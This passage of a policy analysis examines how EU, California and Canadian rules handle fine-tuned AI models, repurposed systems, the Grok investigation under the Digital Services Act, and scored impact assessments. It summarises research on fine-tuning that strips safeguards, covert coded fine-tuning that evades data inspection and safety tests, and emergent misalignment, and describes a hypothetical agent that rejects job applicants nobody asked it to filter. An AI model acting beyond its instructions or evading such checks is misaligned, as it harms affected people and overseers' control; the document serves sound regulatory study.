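Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and another company fine-tunes it. At six operations per parameter per token, the original training took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the one-third threshold is about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company trains all the parameters on 100 million tokens of its own documents, it uses about 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/50,000 of the threshold. At the chip speeds the Commission assumes and an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the fine-tuning would cost about $50, while reaching the threshold would cost about $2.4 million.

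The parameter count appears on both sides of this comparison, so it cancels out. A company that trains all the parameters of a dense model exceeds the threshold only if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. Here that means more than 5 trillion tokens, which is closer to a second pre-training run than to what most people call fine-tuning. The threshold also rises with the amount of data the original developer used. If the original developer had used 30 trillion tokens, the modifier could use up to 10 trillion without exceeding it, even if the same small dataset would change both models' behaviour equally.

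If the original developer hadn't disclosed how much training data it used, the fallback threshold could apply. The threshold would then drop to about 79 billion tokens, which is still about 800 times what the company used for fine-tuning.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, rank methods of customising a model, from prompts, settings and document retrieval at the low end to fine-tuning and distillation at the high end. The methods at the low end involve no training, so they add no training compute and can never reach the compute threshold, however much they change the model's answers.

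### What a new provider has to do

A modifier whose changes to an ordinary general-purpose model cross the threshold has duties only for those changes. It must document the modification, including any new training data, and have a copyright policy and a public summary that cover the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. A modifier that releases the modified model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the parameters doesn't need the technical documentation or the representative, but still needs the copyright policy and the summary.

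None of these duties requires a risk assessment. If the company in the example spent $2.4 million and just crossed the line, the combined training compute would be about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the threshold for systemic risk. The company would have to tell the public about its data, but the rules for general-purpose models wouldn't require it to test whether the new model was dangerous.

If the original model has systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier's duties are much heavier. They include notifying the Commission and assessing the model's systemic risks. According to the April 2025 draft guidelines, the modifier would have to assess the modified model from scratch, using whatever information it could get about the original. The final guidelines don't repeat that sentence, but they apply the full set of systemic-risk duties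 without limiting them to the modification. According to the Commission's FAQ, modifiers only have to document their changes, which is accurate for ordinary models but misleading for those with systemic risk.

### Gaps between two developers

The April draft had a second test, which the final guidelines dropped. It applied when the original model had no systemic risk but the original compute and the modifier's compute together exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The modifier would then have become the provider of a model with systemic risk, as long as it could be expected to know the original model's compute. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would have assessed such a model before. The original provider had no duty to do so, because its version was below the threshold.

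Without this test, some models can pass 10^25 FLOP without anyone being responsible for a systemic-risk assessment. For example, if a modifier adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. The modifier has used less than a third of the original compute, so under the indicative criterion it isn't a provider. The original provider isn't responsible for someone else's training run, although it would have had to notify the Commission if it had done the same training itself. The gap affects original models between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because below that range a modifier that takes the total past 10^25 must also have used more than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still try to designate the modified model, or argue that the change was significant despite the low compute.

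*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that the revoked US Executive Order 14110 didn't specify whether fine-tuning compute counted toward its threshold. SB 53 does count it, so a developer who modifies someone else's model can't start the total from zero.

SB 53 places its duties on frontier developers, and its definition refers to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. The total is above 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. On the most natural reading, though, neither company is a frontier developer, because neither used that much itself. A regulator could argue that the second company also "used" the first company's compute by building on its model. But that reading would make anyone who fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model on a laptop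 a frontier developer, so a court would probably reject it.

If a modification is too small to make the modifier a provider, the original provider remains responsible for the model, and the modifier has no duties under the general-purpose chapter of the AI Act. Other rules can still apply. A modifier that builds the model into a hiring tool has to assess that tool as a high-risk system, and a modifier can also be liable for harm. Hacker and Holweg argue that companies that substantially modify a general-purpose model become "manufacturers" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, and they want this to apply to exactly the companies that count as providers under the AI Act. The Commission states in its guidelines that they do not affect liability law, so a court could hold a modifier liable for harm caused by a $50 fine-tune.

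*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) describes a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model because it found that the parts they had built around the model elicited the content. Such liability gives modifiers a reason to be careful, but it comes after the harm and doesn't produce a risk assessment before launch.

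### Small datasets that change behaviour

The one-third test is based on the expectation that large amounts of compute bring large changes, but evidence on safety training suggests that very small amounts can matter too. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites several studies in which fine-tuning weakened a model's safeguards.

In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, then gave them 330 harmful instructions. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten explicitly harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, was enough to make it follow most of the instructions. Harmless data also weakened the models' safeguards, but less. When the researchers trained both models on Alpaca, a popular set of about 52,000 everyday instructions and answers, the share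 of harmful responses rose from about 5% to over 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from under 1% to 16% for the Llama model.

A likely explanation is that models learn to refuse during a short, late stage of training, and that further training on helpful answers partly overwrites what they learned. If so, a law firm that fine-tunes a model on contracts could weaken the model's refusals without meaning to, and wouldn't notice unless it tested the model on requests unrelated to contracts.

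Fine-tuning can also change more than a model's refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked the model eight selected questions on other subjects. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as malicious advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did so on those questions. Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a security class, which suggests that the model had learned something about the assistant's character and not just about code.

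Later work made the effect easier to produce. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) describes models fine-tuned on narrow datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. It also appeared when the researchers left the original parameters unchanged and trained only a tiny add-on called a LoRA adapter.

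The damage may also be easy to repair. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2025) found that a few hundred good examples could largely restore a misaligned model's behaviour. A modifier can therefore probably fix the problem if it knows to test for it.

These studies show that compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Training on 6,000 examples, at an illustrative 500 tokens each, uses 3 million tokens. The one-third threshold for the 70-billion-parameter model above is more than a million times higher. The studies don't show that most fine-tuned models are dangerous. Qi and colleagues worked with models from 2023, and Betley and colleagues chose their eight questions partly because those questions drew out the effect, which was weaker on broader sets. Few companies would knowingly train a model on bad medical advice, but plenty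 have old code with security flaws that nobody has noticed.

Better measurement wouldn't solve another problem with the legal test. The test covers changes in generality, capabilities and systemic risk, but a model that starts giving malicious advice may be exactly as general and capable as before. The modifier may have increased systemic risk if the original model already had it, but if the original is an ordinary model, the change might not meet even the underlying test, however much compute the modifier used.

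### Why the Commission chose a high line

The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet its criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". It expects the criterion to cover more modifiers as they use more compute. In its FAQ, it presents the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without heavy regulation.

There is a decent case for this. Thousands of small companies and individuals fine-tune models, and most couldn't carry out a systemic-risk assessment. Williams and colleagues point out that fine-tuners may lack access to the original training data and safety tests. A compute line also gives legal certainty. The company in the example can quickly work out that it isn't a provider, without hiring anyone to test for changes in behaviour. When the Commission drafted the guidelines, it considered the main alternative, at least for deciding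 which models are general-purpose, and concluded that benchmarks were still too immature to support reliable criteria.

The Commission also expects a modification above the threshold to involve enough new data to justify the copyright and documentation duties. This reasoning is sound for ordinary models, whose providers' duties are mostly about data and documents, but much weaker for models with systemic risk, where the duties concern the danger the model poses.

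In the April draft, the AI Office said it assumed that, as of that date, "no downstream modification significantly changes systemic risk." Qi and colleagues had published their results a year and a half earlier. The assumption is easier to defend if systemic risk depends mainly on what a model can do. Training a model to stop refusing doesn't add to its knowledge of chemistry, and a determined user might have got around the refusals anyway. But providers often justify releasing a capable model partly by its safeguards. If a modifier removes them for a few dollars, the original assessment no longer describes the modified model.

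Another reason the guidelines give for the line is that the Commission doesn't think the original provider could reasonably have foreseen how a modification above it would change systemic risk. This implies, though the guidelines never state it as a duty, that the provider of a model with systemic risk may be expected to foresee the effects of smaller changes and allow for them in its own assessment. This is a sensible way to divide the work, since one company can test for common kinds of fine-tuning more cheaply than thousands of customers can.

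It is also unclear how strictly the compute threshold applies. The guidelines call it indicative and allow case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could treat someone who removes the safeguards from a leading model as a provider even if doing so took very little compute. The FAQ, however, says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. A modifier would cite that phrase in its defence, although neither document is binding.

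### A lower fraction, or a different test

Lowering the fraction wouldn't help much. At 1%, the company in the example could still use 150 billion tokens, or 1,500 times as many as it did. To catch 3 million tokens, the fraction would have to be below 0.00002%, which would also cover nearly every hobbyist and small business that fine-tunes a model, most of them harmlessly. Compute can distinguish huge modifications from ordinary ones, but not which small modifications are dangerous.

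A more direct approach is to measure the change in behaviour. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes ways to do this. One method compares the two models' scores across a range of abilities. Another compares their individual answers, which can reveal changes that don't show up in the scores. If two models each get 800 of 1,000 questions right but make completely different mistakes, their scores are identical, yet one is right and the other wrong on 400 questions. Because this testing takes time, the study also suggests quicker proxies, such as the fine-tuning method, the compute and the amount of data, once experiments have shown how well these predict changes in behaviour.

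The study sets no threshold, describing this as a policy choice. Setting one would be hard because a large change in behavior may be a sign that the fine-tuning succeeded, as when a translation company adapts a model to its work. The test would have to weigh changes by how much they matter for safety, and a company that modified a model would have to run the test before knowing whether the law applied to the company.

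Pacchiardi and colleagues also considered whether a provider could calculate in advance an upper limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change its model. They know of no technique that can do this and doubt that one will appear soon. Without one, the original provider can't promise that a model will stay within limits after a customer has trained it on unknown data, which makes it hard to extend change plans to other people's fine-tuning.

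Hacker and Holweg would keep a compute threshold and add "consequence scanning", a structured check of whether the modification introduces or amplifies a risk. They borrow failure mode and effects analysis from engineering, which ranks possible failures by how serious they are, how often they are likely to occur and how hard they are to detect. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports that include several accusations against members of one organisation, and the model then falsely accuses another member of a crime. The dataset is small, but someone who went through the likely failures beforehand might have spotted the problem.

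They also recommend that the original developer test the base model with standard benchmarks, and that the modifier test its version in the setting where people will use it. Keeping a copy of the base model would let both companies check later which of them introduced a fault. Small businesses would get a simpler procedure. But the scan depends on the modifier's judgment, and a company that doesn't expect trouble probably won't find any. The scan would need at least a few fixed tests, including some outside the model's new speciality, to catch the effects that Qi and Betley found.

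Regulators could instead list the changes that require an assessment, such as training a model to comply with requests it used to refuse, or training it on hacking or dangerous biology. A list is easy to apply and would catch people who remove safeguards on purpose, at least if they admitted it. It would miss accidental damage caused by training on harmless data. A list might work best for deciding who needs a full assessment, while other businesses that offer a modified model to the public would need only a short standard safety test. If the test took an hour and cost less than the fine-tuning, the argument about burdens would be much weaker.

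Williams and colleagues prefer to start with the original developers, and expect that regulators will need to require them to reduce the risks from modification, for instance by restricting which changes customers can make. They also recommend voluntary guidance for both developers and modifiers, and targeted duties for modifiers only where modifiers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. This would put most of the work on companies that have the resources to do it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that original developers can't predict every modification, and that strict rules could lead developers to forbid useful ones.

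### Fine-tuning services and open weights

How much the original developer can do depends on who holds the model's weights (its parameters). Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API, where the customer uploads data and the developer trains and hosts the new version. Under a footnote in the Commission's guidelines, control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the developer or the customer has modified the model. If the developer counts as the modifier, the customer's version is another version of the developer's own model. For a model with systemic risk, the developer's continuous duty to assess it then covers that version too.

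This seems fair, because the developer can inspect the data, test the fine-tuned model and withdraw it. But these checks can fail. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi and colleagues taught GPT-4 to read and write in a code, using training examples that each looked innocent. The fine-tuned model acted on 99% of harmful requests written in the code, and the method evaded data inspection and safety tests.

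The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can't see who fine-tunes it, on what data or for what purpose. Some modifiers publish their versions and name the original, but others keep them private. Removing safeguards costs very little. *BadLlama* (Gade et al., 2023) describes undoing the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. A licence can forbid removing safeguards, but the developer can't enforce it without first finding who broke it.

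Regulators have the same problem. The Commission can now restrict an open-weight model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but that won't delete copies people have already downloaded. The one-third test doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, so a person who removes an open model's safeguards and publishes the result is as far below the threshold as the law firm with its contracts.

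The developer can still make the dangerous modifications itself before release and test the result. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The result was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" risk level in both areas. OpenAI took this as support for the release.

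This kind of test assumes the safeguards have been removed, which is right for a model that anyone can download. Its result will go out of date, because fine-tuning methods improve and the people using them may find better data. A developer that hosts its model can respond by adding protections or shutting the model down. A developer that has published the weights can rerun the test and warn people about what it finds, but copies already downloaded will keep working.

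## New uses and new settings for an existing system

A customer that fine-tunes a model changes its parameters, and someone can test the changed model. A customer can also make a system riskier without altering it, by using it on different people or for a different decision.

Suppose an online shop uses a tool that detects machine-written text to remove fake product reviews. The tool catches 95% of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If a fifth of the shop's 10,000 reviews are machine-written, the tool flags 2,300 reviews, and 1,900 of those (83%) are fake. A university then buys the tool to look for cheating in 10,000 exam essays, of which only 1% are machine-written. The tool flags 590 essays, and only 95 of those (16%) are machine-written. Its error rates are the same, but most of the students it flags are innocent, and a false accusation harms a student far more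 than a deleted review harms a shopper.

### When the customer becomes the provider

The AI Act's main rule for this situation is Article 25(1)(c). It applies when a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party changes the intended purpose of a system already on the market or in service, so that a system not classified as high-risk becomes high-risk. Whoever makes the change becomes the provider and takes on all of a provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. The university would probably be in this position if the vendor had sold the tool only for checking reviews, because Annex III lists detecting cheating in tests.

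The rule fits awkwardly with the Act's definition of intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in its documents. A customer that finds a new use for a tool doesn't change those documents. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, resolves this for multi-purpose tools by treating the user who chooses the specific use as the one who defines the purpose. That makes sense for a company that builds a product and writes its own instructions, but it is less obvious for a single employee, whose unusual use might instead be "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which doesn't by itself make anyone a provider.

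The vendor stops being the provider of that specific system. Under Article 25(2) as amended in July 2026, it must give the new provider the same documents, warnings and test access as it would after a substantial modification. A chatbot's maker may have little of this ready, because it never had to prepare the file required for a high-risk system. The Act requires "necessary" information and "reasonably expected" access, so the vendor probably doesn't have to write a new file for a customer.

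The information may also be spread across several companies. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a companion to the CERRE paper on changing systems, gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's models. The provider of such a system may not have full information about the model inside it. A company that uses a model through a cloud service has a contract with the cloud company but may not have one with the model's developer.

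A vendor that clearly ruled out high-risk use is exempt from this duty, but CERRE lists several open questions about the exemption, including where the restriction must appear and whether the vendor must support it with technical safeguards. It is also unclear how the exemption fits with Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models, but it does not exempt suppliers that ruled out high-risk use.

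A chatbot's maker could therefore be required, as the supplier of a component, to sign an agreement with a customer that changed the chatbot's purpose, even if it had no other duty to that customer. The maker might still refuse to sign. The customer would then still have all of a provider's duties, and might not be able to launch its product lawfully.

### A recruiting tool, an office assistant and an agent

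In the simplest of CERRE's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the chat system a job description, CVs and a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons for each candidate. The chat system hasn't changed, but filtering job applicants is a listed use, so the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The rule works well here because the company decided to build a recruiting tool and can test it before a definite launch date.

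The assessment can still be difficult. The company can check whether the tool marks down foreign degrees by submitting CVs that are identical except for the university, but the technical file also has to describe where the model's training data came from, which the company can't find out from the outside. If the tool also looks things up while it runs, its sources may change every day. Schnurr points out that a system can combine inputs that rarely change, such as a model fine-tuned once, with others that change constantly.

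In another example, a company gives the chat system to all its staff as an office assistant. Recruiters still screen and rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts. Some also use it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees systematically. CERRE finds it less clear whether this use is close enough to recruitment to make the company a provider.

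The Commission's draft classification guidelines help a little. According to DLA Piper's summary, the key test for a recruitment tool is whether it materially influences a decision about someone. Producing a separate output for each person in the context of that decision is a sign that it does, while standardising the format of CV data, spotting duplicates and planning interviews are signs that it doesn't. Giving a recruiter the final say doesn't help the company because, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains, human involvement can't change a system's purpose.

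A table comparing ten candidates is therefore probably an evaluation of them. It is harder to say whether a plain summary is one. If the assistant leaves out a candidate's second language, the omission could decide who gets an interview when the recruiter reads only the summary, but it hardly matters when the recruiter reads the whole CV. A summary might therefore count as an evaluation when one recruiter uses it but not when a colleague in the same office does.

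It is also hard to say when a new use began. One recruiter might paste a CV into the system, colleagues might copy the idea, and six months later a table comparing candidates might be part of every hiring round. A provider should finish its conformity assessment before first use, but in this case staff would have been using the system for months before anyone at the company realised it was a recruiting system.

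There seems to be another gap when an employer's use qualifies for one of the four exceptions. A provider that relies on an exception has to leave a record, but Article 25(1)(c) makes a customer the provider only if the system becomes high-risk, and a system covered by an exception doesn't. An employer that decides its use is merely preparatory would therefore apparently not have to record that decision, so an inspector would have no record to check.

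Setting a low threshold would cause different problems. CERRE gives the example of a university whose teachers use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then mark students' answers by hand against those solutions. An error in a sample solution could lower hundreds of students' marks. But if this use makes the university a provider, many other everyday uses would make their deployers providers too, and few schools could carry out a conformity assessment of a chatbot they didn't build. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, the advocacy group CDT Europe wants the Commission to specify when deployers take on a provider's responsibilities after changing a system's purpose.

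In CERRE's hardest example, the chat system's provider adds planning and the ability to use outside tools. The system can now work as an agent across a company's computer systems, and it may perform a listed use that nobody chose. For instance, a manager might tell the agent to clear a shared inbox that contains 60 job applications. The agent sorts the applications by how well they fit the advertisement and sends refusals to the bottom 40. The company has now used AI to filter job applicants, and the manager may not find out until somebody complains.

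A company wanted the recruiting tool, and a recruiter asked the office assistant to compare candidates, but nobody asked the agent to filter applicants. Article 25(1)(c) applies only if someone modifies the system's purpose, and CERRE considers it poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour. The provider added the new abilities, the company connected the agent to the inbox, and the manager gave a vague instruction, so there is some case for holding each of them responsible, but each also has some excuse.

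Agents often call on search engines and other web services, and Schnurr notes that the operator of such a service may not know the service has become part of a high-risk system. The company could hardly sign a written agreement with every website its agent might visit. The open-source exception often won't apply, because a service can be free to use without being open source.

One possible answer is to treat the decision to grant access as the change of purpose. A company that lets an agent into applicants' files without restricting what it does there has accepted that the agent may filter applicants. This approach would make clear who is responsible and when the purpose changed, and would give companies a reason to keep agents out of places where they aren't needed. But it stretches the Act's wording, since connecting an agent to an inbox isn't obviously a statement about what the agent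 is for. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could address the point.

### Products sold for everything

The Commission's draft classification guidelines would return some of this burden to the original provider. Under the draft, a product sold for almost any purpose counts as intended for high-risk uses too, unless the provider consistently excludes those uses. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

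A chatbot that met this description would have been high-risk from the start, and its provider would need a conformity assessment. A customer that used it to rank applicants wouldn't become the provider under Article 25(1)(c), because that rule covers only systems not already classified as high-risk. The customer could still become the provider in other ways, such as by selling the chatbot under its own name.

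DLA Piper says that broadly marketed systems are effectively presumed to have high-risk purposes, and thinks this presumption may be hard to avoid. Many providers of general-purpose systems advertise uses in recruitment or public-sector decisions, so to avoid it they would have to change their marketing as well as their terms.

BSA, a trade group for business software companies, objects in its July submission, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), that the relevant paragraphs "effectively eliminate the GPAI system category" (GPAI means general-purpose AI). It wants the Commission to give providers credit for contracts that forbid high-risk uses, and to show with examples which limits are sufficient. BSA argues that the customer who chooses a high-risk use should be responsible for it, because the provider may be unable to see or control what customers do.

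BSA has a financial interest in this answer, but the draft's use of foreseeability is open to criticism. Almost any office task is a foreseeable use of a capable chatbot, and the Act already classifies foreseeable uses outside the intended purpose as misuse. The Commission can reply that its presumption applies only after a provider has presented the product as good for nearly everything, which brings recruitment within the stated purpose.

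The practical objection is more serious. A provider that accepted the presumption would have to show that one chatbot met the requirements for uses ranging from exam marking to asylum claims. Hardly any provider would attempt this, and most would instead rewrite their documents to exclude high-risk uses. A clear exclusion would also release them from the duty to help a customer that changed the chatbot's purpose. The draft could therefore leave customers with the same responsibility as before but less information.

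The Commission's position is strongest when a provider's terms forbid use in recruitment but its sales staff demonstrate CV ranking, because that provider plainly intends the use. The draft is harsher on a provider that has never mentioned recruitment, and the final version could reasonably treat the two differently.

### The deployer's own assessment

The fundamental rights assessment under Article 27 is better suited to changes of setting, because it describes how an organisation uses a system and whom it affects. Suppose a city uses a high-risk system to check who qualifies for housing support, and later starts using it for disability support too. If the vendor assessed the system for public benefits in general, the vendor's conformity assessment may cover both uses. But the city's fundamental rights assessment is out of date, because the decision process, the people affected and the harm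 they face have all changed.

After first use, the city has to update the assessment only if it "considers" that something has changed, so an update depends on someone there remembering the assessment and realising that the new benefit may affect it. The city can also rely on an earlier assessment, its own or the provider's, in "similar cases". It might well regard disability support as similar to housing support, though a claimant whose disability prevents them from managing a long online form might disagree.

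The duty also depends on the city knowing that it has a high-risk system. Benefits staff who begin asking an office assistant which claims look doubtful may never think of it as a high-risk system. Once the city recognises that it is, the city probably has two assessments to complete, one as provider and one as deployer. A retailer that discovers it is using a high-risk system in hiring has only the provider's assessment to complete, because Article 27 doesn't cover ordinary private employers.

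### Grok and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), another EU law, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services every year. They must also do so before adding any feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks, regardless of the feature's purpose or how much compute went into the model behind it.

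The European Commission is applying this rule to the social network X and its built-in chatbot, Grok. It opened an investigation on 26 January 2026, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, including the spread of manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material. It is also examining whether X sent it a risk assessment report before deploying the functions with a critical impact. If proven, these failures would breach Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2) of the Digital Services Act, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*.

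On the same day, the Commission widened an investigation, begun in December 2023, into the recommender systems X uses to choose which posts people see. The investigation now also covers X's announced switch to a recommender based on Grok. This is closer to a pure change of use, because a model known as a chatbot would be used to choose what people read.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes a new feature that let X users in late 2025 and early 2026 have Grok alter photos of real people with a short text prompt. Some used it to undress children in photos. Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images that users generated and spread on X at 23,000 or more. An image editor in a design program has the same basic ability, but its user has to find a photo and then somewhere to publish the result. The feature was much more dangerous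 on X because the platform supplied both the photos and the audience.

In January 2026, X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing and had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation. These steps addressed the complaint about the images but not the complaint about the missing assessment. X had published three annual risk reports under the DSA, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on X a "low risk item".

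The annual reports don't prove that X never sent the Commission a separate report about Grok. The investigation has to establish whether it did. X might also argue that its reports didn't need to cover Grok because Grok is a different service. Vergnolle rejects this argument after studying the legal and technical links between the two. She identifies three variants of Grok and concludes that it is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. She wants the Commission to define "related system" clearly so that platforms can't leave built-in services out of their assessments.

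Even with that definition, the platform must make the first judgment about whether a feature will have a critical impact before it has studied the feature properly. A platform that rates the risk as low therefore has a reason not to look further. The DSA's trigger is better targeted than a list of uses because it depends on the change in risk, but it relies just as heavily on the company's honesty and imagination.

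Vergnolle treated the investigation as still open on 3 December 2026, and the Commission has set no public deadline, according to CADE's *Commission expands DSA investigation into X to cover Grok integration*. The investigation is separate from an earlier DSA case, in which the Commission fined X €120 million, partly over its blue checkmarks. X is challenging that fine in court with the US government's support, according to Cook and Chan's September report, *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

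A case against Meta suggests how long the Grok case could take. The Commission opened the Meta case in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings, on scam advertisements, on 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can now reply before any final decision. At the same pace, X would receive preliminary findings on Grok in about September 2028. A confirmed breach can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, but a fine imposed years later does little to help the people in the pictures.

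The same trigger will soon apply to a general-purpose chatbot in its own right. The Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under the DSA at the end of August 2026, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. The extra duties start four months after designation. From then on, before OpenAI gives ChatGPT a major new ability, it will have to consider whether that ability could have a critical impact on the risks the DSA covers. For some upgrades, this could require an assessment that the AI Act's high-risk rules wouldn't.

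### Who would notice

Unlike a new feature on a public platform, a company's new use for an office assistant can go unnoticed by anyone outside the company. CERRE finds no direct duty to tell the original provider about the new use, just as it finds none for a substantial modification. The new provider must register its high-risk system in the EU database, but it will do so only if it knows that it has become a provider. A recruiter who pastes CVs into a chatbot probably doesn't know that the law might treat their employer as a provider.

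The original provider isn't well placed to find out either. CERRE thinks the provider of a general-purpose system may find it difficult or impossible to monitor every use if it has many API customers, and may see little of what they do even if it has few. It is unclear whether the Act expects providers to try. A provider could scan requests for signs of a listed use, and thousands of CVs sent with the same prompt would be fairly easy to spot. But business contracts often limit its inspection of customers' data, and a recruiter's occasional request looks much like other office work.

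Scanning would also produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider has 200,000 business customers and 1% of them use its chatbot to assess job applicants. A detector as accurate as the one that checked the exam essays would flag 11,800 customers, about 9,900 of them wrongly. The provider would have to question every flagged customer or ignore the results. It might also prefer not to know how customers use the chatbot, because evidence that thousands of them use it for recruitment would make it harder to claim that recruitment isn't one of its purposes.

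The people affected by a system's new use usually know the least about it. The AI Act requires deployers to tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. An employer that doesn't realise its AI assistant has become a listed high-risk system won't tell applicants, so those it rejects have no reason to complain to the authority, which then has nothing to follow up.

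The organisation using the system is in a position to notice new uses, because it can see what its staff do and decides what its AI agents can access. For example, it could ask recruiters every quarter what they use an AI assistant for, read a sample of their prompts, and block agents from applicants' files unless someone has approved the use. These checks are cheap compared with a conformity assessment, but they may reveal that the organisation needs one, which gives it a reason to avoid the checks.

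## Reassessment by schedule, incident or change in risk

An organisation can put off checking how its staff use an AI system, usually without anyone outside knowing. A fixed review date removes that choice, because the review is due whether or not anyone has noticed a change. Other rules require a review after an incident or whenever the risk grows, even if the software hasn't changed. Canada's federal government, California and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) combine these rules in different ways. The six-month updates in the EU's Code of Practice and the yearly assessments under the Digital Services Act also follow fixed schedules.

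### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's rules cover federal departments that use any "system, tool, or statistical model" to make an administrative decision about a client, meaning a decision that affects legal rights, privileges or interests. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only assist an official and those that only apply rules people wrote. It would therefore cover a points table written by people, which probably falls outside the EU's AI Act.

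Departments complete the same questionnaire for every system in scope. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75. The department completes it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, then publishes the second set of results.

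Suppose a department builds a tool that approves or refuses grants for job training. A year later it starts using the tool for disability benefits as well, with medical records as a new input. With invented answers, the scores might look like this:

| Risk area | Maximum | At launch | After the new use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 | 14 |
| System | 17 | 9 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 8 | 8 |
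| Decision | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Impact | 52 | 28 | 36 |
| Data | 55 | 27 | 33 |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 88 | 104 |

At launch the raw score is 52% of the maximum, which falls in Level III, or "high impact" (51% to 75%). But the department has earned 60 of the 75 mitigation points, for measures such as audit trails, bias checks and a way to appeal. That is 80%, the minimum for a 15% reduction in the raw score. The reduction brings the final score to 74.8 points, or 44% of the maximum, which puts the tool in Level II, "moderate impact".

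With 59 mitigation points, the department would have received no deduction. Under the 2023 text, a Level II system can make decisions without direct human involvement. At Level III, a person must make the final decision, and the department's deputy head, its top civil servant, must approve the system. One mitigation point could therefore determine whether anyone reads an application before it is refused. The same is true for any raw score from 87 to 99.

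The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen senior accountability, testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The extent of human involvement still depends on the impact level.

Under the scoring instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must select the lowest-scoring option. This is strict for mitigation questions but hard to defend for risk questions, because a department that hasn't found out who a mistake would hurt gets a lower risk score than one that has.

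Extending the tool to disability benefits changes its scope, so the department has to update the assessment. The new raw score is 104, which the deduction reduces to 88.4, or 52%. This puts the tool at Level III, so officials have to take over the final decisions. That requirement gives the department a reason to delay the update, since the impact level changes only when the department completes a new assessment.

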